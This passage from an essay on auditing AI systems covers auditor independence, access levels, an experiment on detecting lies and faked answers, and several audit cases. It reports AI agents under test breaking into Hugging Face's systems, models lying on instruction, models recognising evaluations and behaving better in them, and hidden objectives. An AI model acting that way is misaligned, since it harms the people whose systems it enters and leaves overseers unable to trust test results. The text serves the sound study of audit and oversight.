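Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, with more capacity than the trial could use. A lottery only works with a pool of firms that can do one another's work. Such a pool exists for calculating impact ratios but barely exists for testing the most advanced models. Gujarat's regulator had also cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial, so plants had good reason to clean up once the regulator could trust the readings. New York's hiring law sets no pass mark, so an employer has much less reason to fix a low ratio.

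Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and there seems to be no similar trial with AI auditors. New York would be a good place for one. The city could assign auditors by lottery to half of the employers that publish audits, pay those auditors from a pool, and have someone else recalculate a sample of the ratios.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. For audits of the leading AI developers, it proposes several safeguards:

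- Auditors disclose their financial ties, and the lead auditor holds no shares in the company.
- People who move between an AI company and an audit firm wait for a period before working on that company's audits.
- Audit firms keep audits separate from consulting and avoid depending on any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but it may have to be higher in AI because there are so few clients.
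- Contracts follow standard terms, so companies can't shop around for an auditor who will accept worse ones.

The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Independence | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | The auditor discloses conflicts of interest | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
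| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Accredited auditors, waiting periods and several sources of revenue | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Several auditors, whom someone other than the company pays | Deception that compromises the auditors' own monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

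The levels are useful because an auditor who uses them has to state what the audit could not have found. A report of "no evidence of bias" means little if the auditor spent three weeks relying on the company's word.

But only AAL-3 and AAL-4 require someone other than the auditee to pay for the audit, and neither was feasible when the proposal came out in January 2026. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Both levels still allow the auditee to pay, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat. The proposal calls for urgent research on alternatives, including payment by insurers, customers in high-stakes industries, or a levy or pool run by a regulator.

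Insurers have reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they would leave large gaps in auditing for ethics risk. A lonely man whose AI companion makes him feel guilty for going to bed will probably never file a claim, so the insurer has little reason to pay anyone to look for this behavior.

Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could profit from more demand for audits. By the proposal's own logic, readers should take that into account, although it also lists at length what each level can't detect, which is not typical of a sales pitch.

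### Boards that audit the auditors

Another remedy is to have someone check the auditors' work. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim and colleagues (2025) argue that publishing more standards can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and soon fall behind the technology. Drawing on fields such as aviation, nuclear energy and accounting, they propose a permanent board to keep revising the standards and methods.

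*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a board with more power over individual auditors. The board would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI board would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine or expel those who seriously broke the rules. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the engineers did in Gujarat.

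A board of this kind re-checks audits but still lets the company choose its auditor. It could expel lenient auditors, but Gujarat's regulator already had that power when 29% of readings were false. The threat of expulsion deters auditors only if the board repeats enough audits to catch the lenient ones.

The board also needs to be independent. Lam and colleagues note the concern that companies will shape auditing standards to suit themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving many of the seats to people from outside both the AI and audit industries, and letting several governments appoint and remove members. For ethics risk, some seats should go to people the systems affect, because a board of accountants and app makers might not think to write a standard on, for example, what an AI companion may say to users at bedtime.

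### Grading an audit by its weakest point

An auditor with no financial ties to the auditee can still share its blind spots, and this problem is growing because auditors now use AI to examine AI. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading three kinds of independence from 0 to 3. It uses "substrate" to mean the model, tools and other technical components a system depends on.

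| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what the two systems share | Evidence: who could have altered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | The same model and tools | The audited system, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools | The operator or the software provider |
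| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody, without leaving a trace, once the record exists |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays | No AI components | Nobody, and the provider can't invent records either |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If the résumé vendor hires an outside firm (2), which uses the ranker's own model to reread the résumés (0) and relies on the vendor's ordinary logs (1), the overall grade is 0. If the model has learned to penalize career gaps, the auditor's copy will not flag the rankings that result.

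The reasoning behind the substrate grade is statistical. If the ranker and the auditor's AI each miss a proportion p of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss a fault = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each misses 10%, two unrelated systems both miss 1% of faults, while two that fail on exactly the same cases both miss 10%. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about as much information as two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which both systems would miss about 5%. Adding more judges hardly helps, since at that correlation even a hundred would be worth fewer than three independent votes. (The judges in that study rated AI-written text, so the figure may not hold for audits.)

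Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how many faults different audits would find and report. An outside firm that uses the auditee's model family would find and report 9% of the kind of fault it handles worst. An internal team with a different model and well-protected records would find and report 52%. These figures come from assumed inputs, not measurements of real audits.

The model assumes that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90% of the faults it catches, which looks optimistic compared with the Gujarat results. At the Gujarat plants under the old rules, 44% of the engineers' readings were over the limit, but auditors reported only about 16% as over, so they reported at most about 35% of the violations. The comparison isn't exact, because some of those auditors may never have measured anything. Still, using 35% instead of 90% would lower the worst-case result for the model's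 best audit by a hired firm from 77% to 30%.

The overall grade can also mislead. The internal team that surfaces 52% has a grade of 1, because it reports to the company's own management. An audit with a 2 on all three scales has a higher grade but surfaces only 46%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three numbers.

The scheme has another weakness for ethics risk. It counts a human reviewer as sharing no components with the AI, but the two can share attitudes. Five recruiters who all distrust career gaps would share the ranker's bias and still get full marks for substrate.

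### China's rule on reviewing twice

China sensibly bars service centres from re-examining projects they have already reviewed, since a centre would rarely want to admit that its first opinion was wrong. The authorities, not the developer, also choose who carries out the re-examination, so the arrangement is closer to the Gujarat trial than New York's law is.

However, the ban affects few projects, because most never reach re-examination. For those that do, re-examination could reveal that a committee was careless, but if the developer's description left out the job applicants, the experts may overlook them too. Two centres in the same province may also share experts and answer to the same officials.

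The ban also does not stop a centre from advising a company on its application and then reviewing that application. Some centres may well do both, since the ministry's research arm plans to offer advice as well as reviews. A centre that told a company how to present its risks will find it awkward to reject the application. Banning centres from reviewing their own clients would prevent this.

### What an auditor has to know

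The Gujarat auditors had the right degrees and still filed false reports. Independence is not enough either, since New York City's enforcement staff had no stake in the employers they checked but missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors found.

There is little agreement on what an AI auditor must know or do. More than half of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed name no specific auditor role. Together, the reviewed documents describe more than 28 approaches to auditing 33 qualities. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists missing competencies among the field's problems, along with frameworks that differ in scope, metrics or method.

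ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, is for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A management system is a company's policies, roles and procedures for handling AI, such as who approves a new model and how staff deal with complaints. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on the general rules for certifiers, who must be impartial and may not sell advice on management systems. It adds requirements specific to AI, including the knowledge that auditors need. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that ISO/IEC 42006 covers only the first of their three kinds of independence.

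A management-system certificate covers a company's procedures, not its products. Suppose the résumé vendor's procedures require a bias test every three months and a written decision by a senior manager. One test shows that men's names get callbacks four percentage points more often than women's, and the manager writes that the gap is acceptable. The vendor could keep its certificate because it followed its procedures, even though the ranker still favours men. For this reason, the general rules forbid companies to put a management-system mark on a product.

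The certificate still has some value because good procedures also apply to the next version of the ranker, whereas a product test covers only one version. Someone who wants to know about the ranker needs both the test and the certificate, and should be suspicious of a vendor that offers a certificate about the company when asked about the product.

### Illinois from 2028

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York regulate the same companies but don't require such audits, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. The Illinois requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company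 first qualifies, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the Act, including whether it has published a safety framework and followed it. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of the models the Act covers. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

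In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit method, and list the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives a redacted copy, and the developer makes the redactions.

The Act adopts none of the four changes from the Gujarat trial. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act's section on audits does not assign anyone to repeat any of the work. In some respects the Act is looser than Gujarat's old system, which required plants to change auditors after three years. The signature and the published report are improvements, because auditors who put their name to a finding have more to lose if it turns out to be false.

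The audit also covers very little ethics risk. The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition excludes a model that unfairly rejects a million job applicants or an AI companion that harms its users one at a time. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so it writes part of the standard that the auditor applies.

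### Shortage, concentration and false comfort

One objection to requiring third-party audits is that there are too few people to do them. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the organisations specialising in outside safety evaluations of the most advanced models have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. If a law requires more audits than competent people can carry out, companies will buy bad audits.

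To address the shortage, the proposal would accredit auditors, let specialist firms work together, and train academics who already have many of the skills. Illinois has allowed about 18 months before its duty begins. The shortage is less severe for many uses of AI, because their audits don't require rare expertise such as knowledge of biological weapons. An audit of a résumé ranker needs a statistician, someone who knows employment law, and some people who have applied for jobs.

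Auditors' scarcity gives them limited bargaining power because there are even fewer leading developers. An evaluator that upsets one of these developers may lose access to its next model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this could discourage critical findings.

Another objection is that the people able to evaluate AI independently are concentrated in rich countries. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, funding and model access were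 at most partly independent.

This can cause ethics audits to miss problems. A tester in London may not know how patients in Nairobi describe chest pain, and so may never discover that a triage assistant misunderstands them. Joint exercises help, since a fraud test in Kiswahili is better than none. But Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators also need control over priorities, methods, publication and whether the work continues. They treat free computing credits from a provider as giving only partial control because the provider can withdraw them, which leaves evaluators dependent on credits much as the Gujarat auditors were dependent on fees.

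The last objection is that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it reassures people without examining much. A job applicant who reads "independently audited", for example, may stop asking questions. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors under New York's law have an incentive to meet only the minimum independence requirements, even if these don't protect the quality of their work.

Gujarat's old audits were so unreliable that the regulator hardly used them, but new terms of work for auditors removed most of the false reports within two years. Bad audits may therefore be a reason to change how auditors are chosen and paid rather than to give up on auditing. However, Gujarat's regulator already knew that the reports were unreliable, while most job applicants have no way of knowing whether an audit is reliable. With a statement at the top of each audit, they could learn who chose the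 auditor, who paid, and whether anyone had repeated the tests.

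## What the auditor can see

An honest and competent auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company shows them too little. An auditor who only reads the résumé vendor's policies can't tell whether its ranker favours men. Running the ranker could show that, but not whether the vendor already knew. For many ethics questions, how many tests the auditor can run and whether they can read users' logs or talk to an engineer matter more than how far they can look inside the model, which is what auditors and companies mostly argue about.

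### Kinds of access

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor also sees the model's internal computations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probability the model gave to each word of its reply.

These terms cover only the model. An ethics audit may need other evidence too:

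| What the auditor gets | A question it can help answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the ranker treat identical résumés alike whatever the name? | Why it doesn't, and whether real applicants get the same treatment |
| Internal computations | Does the ranker infer an applicant's sex from her hobbies and use it in the score? | Whether the employer acts on the score |
| Training data | Did the past hiring decisions it learned from already penalise career gaps? | Whether the finished ranker does so too |
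| Documents | Who approved the sale of a ranker with a known gap, and for what reason? | Whether staff follow the written procedure |
| Usage logs | How often does the companion app answer a real goodbye with a guilt appeal? | What happens to users after they close the app |
| Staff interviews | Did anyone object to the guilt appeals, and what did the manager reply? | Anything the staff don't know or are afraid to mention |

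An auditor needs enough time and computing power to use all of this well. Emotional dependence can take months to develop, so an auditor with two weeks can test what the companion says at bedtime but not whether its users grow lonelier. Computing power limits how many test conversations an auditor can run and how thoroughly software can analyse them.

Adan and colleagues draw on AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent evaluations. Under this standard, evaluators should also be free to send whatever queries they like, follow up on surprises, and decide what to test and how to present the results. Few evaluators get all of this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and developers that offer more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

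### An experiment with three audits

Giving auditors more access has drawbacks, and until recently there was little evidence on how much it improves an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three audits and varied three resources in each: how much of the model the auditor sees, how many queries or transcripts they have, and how much computing power they can use.

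A small neural network called a probe stood in for the auditor. The researchers trained it on examples with known answers, gave it the evidence a real auditor would have at that level of access, and then scored it on examples it had not seen. "Compute" here means the probe's size, measured in adjustable parameters. The team ran every combination of resources 64 times because luck in training can make one probe better than another.

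| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | How much do average predictions differ between two groups? | Does the reported answer belong to this input or to another one? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
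| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one internal layer |

For the fairness gap, a larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, as long as the probe was reasonably large. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. One would expect this, since the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and an auditor with enough outputs can estimate it from them alone.

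Hiring audits need far more than 100 queries. If a ranker selects about 30% of applicants and an auditor tests 50 men and 50 women, the standard error of the gap is about nine percentage points, so the auditor could not distinguish a two-point gap from chance. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 4,200 applicants of each sex, though using paired résumés can reduce that number. A vendor that gives full access to its model's internals but allows only 100 queries has therefore given the auditor very little.

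### Substituted answers

The second audit concerns cheating by the developer. For example, an auditor might submit the résumé of a woman whom the ranker would reject, and the developer might send back the ranker's answer for a similar applicant whom it would accept. In the experiment, the false answer came from the most similar input that the classifier put in the opposite class with about the same confidence, which makes the substitution hard to spot.

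Goyal and colleagues measured success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.

When the probe saw only the classifier's yes or no, it scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A bare "yes" looks the same whichever résumé produced it, so the probe would have had to learn to imitate the classifier to notice anything wrong. Seeing the classifier's numerical score added 0.08 on average. The internal layer closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input 0.05. Together these bring the average to about 0.69, which is better than guessing but a poor basis for accusing anyone of fraud. With this added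 access, extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

A developer could fake the internal computations too, although faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer. An unannounced test is an easier defence, because the company does not know which answers to falsify, but the experiment did not cover it. To test the résumé ranker this way, the auditor would probably need help from an employer that already has a licence.

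### Lies, familiar and new

For the third audit, the researchers used existing transcripts in which a user asks a language model whether a statement is true. The model had hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

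Without access to any internal layers, 3,000 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. So 30 times as much data nearly made up for the lack of internal access. Each layer after the first added 0.01 or less on average, so a company that won't open its whole model could offer one layer and, for this kind of audit, withhold very little of value.

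The averages hide differences between models. With only the text of the reply, the score was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral was the only one of the four models whose score kept improving with deeper layers. If regulators based access rules on tests of Gemma, auditors of Mistral could have too little access.

The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on familiar kinds and 0.67 on new ones, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something when a user states a harmful purpose. On one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions, two of the models' detectors did slightly worse than chance. Training on more transcripts often made the results on new kinds of lies a little worse, perhaps because the probes learned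 to detect instructions to lie rather than lying itself.

The drop from 0.99 to 0.67 greatly reduces the share of lies the detector catches. If the suspicion scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts that 10% of honest replies will be wrongly flagged, the detector catches about 98% of lies at 0.99 and about 25% at 0.67. An auditor of the companion app would be closer to the second case. The character can falsely say "I was miserable all day without you" without being instructed to lie, and many guilt appeals contain no false statement.

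These figures have several limitations. The classifiers in the first two audits had only five inputs each and learned from synthetic data, so they were far simpler than a commercial résumé ranker. The third audit used real language models but mainly tested them on instructed lies from a benchmark. The contour charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well every combination performs. On the other hand, someone may invent a better probe, so the results are a lower limit on what an auditor could do with the same resources.

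### Whether black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) states its conclusion in its title. Adan and colleagues cite it for the slightly narrower claim that black-box access is insufficient for many rigorous audits. The experiment supports this narrower claim.

Black-box access can be enough when the audit criterion is about outputs. With enough queries, an auditor can measure the gap in callbacks, the share of emergencies that the triage assistant misses, or the share of goodbyes met with a guilt appeal, provided that the answers are genuine and the tests resemble real use. For these audits, the effort of seeking white-box access may be better spent on getting more queries.

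Black-box access isn't enough for an auditor who receives only yes-or-no answers from a developer and must establish whether they are genuine. It may also fail when the auditor is looking for something the outputs rarely reveal. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. For lie detection, internal access clearly helped with familiar lies, but another study they cite found only a weak advantage for white-box detectors over black-box ones.

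This distinction doesn't matter for other ethics questions. An auditor needs documents and interviews to find out whether an applicant rejected by the ranker can reach a human being, or whether the people whose private messages were used to train the companion agreed to it, because no layer of the model contains that information. Goyal and colleagues did not test the value of documents or interviews, though they suggest that others could add documents and logs to the same kind of experiment.

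### Models that recognise tests

Even genuine outputs can mislead if a model behaves differently during a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), whom Goyal and colleagues cite, report that language models can often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. A model can behave differently in tests without planning to deceive anyone. Test messages tend to be short and tidy, with no earlier conversation, and the model may have learned in training that careful replies to such messages score better.

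Suppose the companion answers 10% of real goodbyes with a guilt appeal. It recognises 80% of the auditor's conversations as tests and uses no guilt appeals in those. The auditor then measures

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised) = 10% × 0.2 = 2%

If the limit is 4%, the app passes. More testing makes the wrong figure look more reliable because it narrows the margin of error. After 10,000 test conversations, the auditor can report 2% with a margin of only 0.3 points. The auditor can't correct for the error without knowing how many tests the model recognised.

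Published scores have a similar weakness. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which roughly test whether a model does what people want, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

A system's ability to recognise a test matters more in some audits than in others. A ranker that reads one ordinary-looking résumé at a time has few clues that it is being tested, because the bias shows up only when the auditor compares thousands of answers. A chatbot has more clues when a user with no earlier conversations writes "Right, I'm off to bed". Auditors can make such a test more realistic with a longer conversation and compare the results with logs of real use. If the chatbot responds with guilt appeals to 2% of goodbyes in the tests and 10% in the logs, the auditor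 can report the discrepancy as a finding.

Internal access might help if researchers can find signs in a model's computations that it has recognised a test. But a detector trained on one set of tests may miss when the model recognises a test from another set, much as the lie detectors missed new kinds of lies.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, and they took no payment. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

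They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. Both sides agreed beforehand on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI proposed one of the questions, which was whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach went, how well the company had investigated it, and whether it was part of a broader pattern.

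The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data and conversations with staff. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

The data show why an auditor should ask who chose the sample. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That sample could show what happened in the worst cases but not how common they were. On the third visit the team received 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board. The team then picked 100 messages from the board at random, tried to trace each to a transcript, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor of the companion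 app could similarly ask a few hundred users for their own copies of their chats and check whether those chats appear in the logs the company supplied.

The team had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. This is close to the worst case in Ghanem and Al-Bander's grading of what an auditor's tools share with the audited system. Wijk and colleagues warn that they could not rule out deliberately misleading analysis. OpenAI also supplied the computing credits, worth about $400,000.

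OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used, but the investigators say that they note any other redaction important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft. The most serious limit was therefore the choice of questions. The report does not establish whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and the omission does not imply that they were.

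### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had more time at Anthropic, where it assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, and held about fifteen interviews. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

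Readers saw much less of the evidence than the auditor did. The opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

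That is much better than redacting in silence, but outsiders still can't see the evidence they most need to check. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Chan and Huamani mention disagreements within its team. Outsiders can usually take an expert's word for a clear measurement, but they need to see the evidence themselves when experts could reasonably interpret it in different ways.

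Deep access has still led to criticism that nobody could have made from outside. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the public version of an August report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. In May, METR (2026) had found that another of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was small and badly framed. Anthropic gave METR more access after that. This is some evidence that evaluators can be critical without losing access, though one case can't prove it.

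Neither inquiry examined everyday ethics risks like unfair hiring, but the same terms would cause trouble in an audit that did. If the résumé vendor set the questions, it could leave out any about disabled applicants. If it controlled publication, it could let the auditor announce that the ranker is "broadly fair" while redacting the callback rates.

### Trade secrets and private conversations

Companies give two main reasons for limiting access, and they deserve different treatment.

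One concern about white-box access is secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information about the company's safety work would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The concern is real, but it also applies to ordinary queries. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used these to work out features of a model's design, extract training data and train imitations, so a company that already sells its model to the public has accepted part of the risk.

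To protect a company's secrets during an audit, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having AI summarise material too sensitive to share. It points out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. The AI summary is the weaker idea, because the auditor then has to trust whoever runs the summariser.

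The other reason is privacy. A companion app's logs may contain a user's affairs, illnesses and thoughts of suicide, along with secrets about friends who never signed up for the app. Removing names doesn't help much when the conversation would identify the user to anyone who knows them. Reading the logs to check whether the app wrongs its users could therefore violate their privacy.

So secrecy mainly justifies limiting what an auditor publishes, while privacy can also justify limiting what the auditor reads. For the companion, the auditor could write the program that counts guilt appeals, watch the company run it on all the logs, and take away only the totals. Users could donate full conversations so the auditor can check whether the program counts correctly. Volunteers may differ from other users, but this matters less than it would in a survey because their conversations are used to test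 the program.

Companies can also use privacy as an excuse. Privacy is a reason for the résumé vendor to protect applicants' files, but it doesn't justify refusing to let an auditor run 10,000 queries with invented applicants.

### Embedded and distant evaluators

Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, work inside a company with what Anthropic calls "employee-like access". Distant evaluators work from outside, with the same access as the public or ordinary customers. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators with deep access and many with more independence but less access.

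Embedded evaluators can learn what a company knew and when. They can ask engineers informally about odd results and notice when a public report leaves something out. But they work at the company's desks, on its computers and often with its credits. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but a team that needs the company's laptops depends on it to some extent. Only a few people can work this way, and others cannot easily repeat their work.

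Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI inquiry, is wary of relying on the opaque judgement of such people. She argues that the science of how people could lose control of AI is too young for auditors to verify companies' claims in the way the word "audit" suggests, and that real standards can't be developed without evidence that others can see. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

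Distant evaluators are better placed to run repeatable tests. Several teams can run the same paired résumés, publish everything and find one another's mistakes, and the vendor can't stop them from reporting a gap. They can also test a companion app without identifying themselves, which helps prevent the maker from substituting different answers for the test. They can't find out whether the maker intended the app's appeals to guilt.

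Which kind is better therefore depends on the question. For measuring a callback gap, ten remote teams with plenty of queries will probably be more useful than one team working at the vendor. For investigating a complaint that managers ignored warnings about lonely users, the team at the vendor is more useful. If a company refuses to open its model, an auditor who wants to measure a gap can ask for more queries instead and lose little. An auditor who suspects that the company is falsifying yes-or-no answers should not accept more queries as a substitute, because the probe scored no better than chance however many of those answers it had.

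## Whether ethics risks can be compared across applications

Suppose a regulator can hire one more inspector and must decide which of two audited products to assign them to. One audit found that a résumé ranker selects men for callbacks at a rate four percentage points higher than equally qualified women. The other found that a companion app answers 10% of goodbyes with a guilt appeal. Both auditors were honest and saw everything they asked to see. But the two percentages measure different harms, so comparing them doesn't help the regulator decide.

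A fair comparison of ethics risk in two applications has to meet four conditions:

1. Both assessments measure the same thing.
2. They use the same scale, so that a score of 10 means as much harm or wrong in one use as in the other.
3. They cover each use about equally well.
4. The people who rely on the comparison agree on how much each value counts, for instance fairness against privacy.

### What "fairness" means in each use

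Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes a 1955 definition by Cronbach and Meehl, under which the question of construct validity arises whenever a test stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. Fairness is one such quality.

In hiring, fairness usually means that equally qualified people have an equal chance of an interview. In triage, it means that equally ill people have an equal chance of urgent care, even if some of them describe their symptoms badly. Equal treatment hardly matters for the companion app, because the complaint is that it takes advantage of lonely users, and it may do this to all of them alike. If three auditors each reported a fairness score of 80, one for each application, the scores would measure different things.

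Tests with the same label can also measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 48 benchmarks ranked 53 language models, after dropping eight others that gave unreliable rankings or barely separated the models. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. This mostly held for abilities such as reasoning. For bias, refusing harmful requests and recognising unsafe content, the rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs didn't agree at all.

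The bias benchmark BBQ includes a question about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. When asked who is strong, a model should answer that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model, so a company could advertise a model as fairer when it only reasons better.

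Benchmarks also tended to agree when they scored answers the same way, for example by using a language model as the judge. Overall, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a safety concept can depend on the task, the user and the norms that apply, so two good bias tests may measure two real kinds of bias. A regulator still can't treat "bias" in one report as the same thing as "bias" in another.

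### Equal error rates, unequal precision

Two measures of fairness can conflict even within one application. For example, group A might have 50 qualified people among its 100 applicants, and group B might have 20 among its 100. In both groups, a ranker accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 16 |
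| Unqualified and accepted | 5 | 8 |
| Share of accepted people who are qualified | 40/45 = 89% | 16/24 = 67% |
| Share of the whole group accepted | 45% | 24% |

The error rates are equal across groups, so an applicant's chances depend only on whether she is qualified. But the ranker's precision, the share of accepted people who are qualified, is much lower in group B. The ranker also does badly on New York's measure, the impact ratio, which is 24/45, or 0.53.

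If b is the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified people the ranker accepts, and f the share of unqualified people it accepts, then

precision = tb / (tb + f(1 − b))

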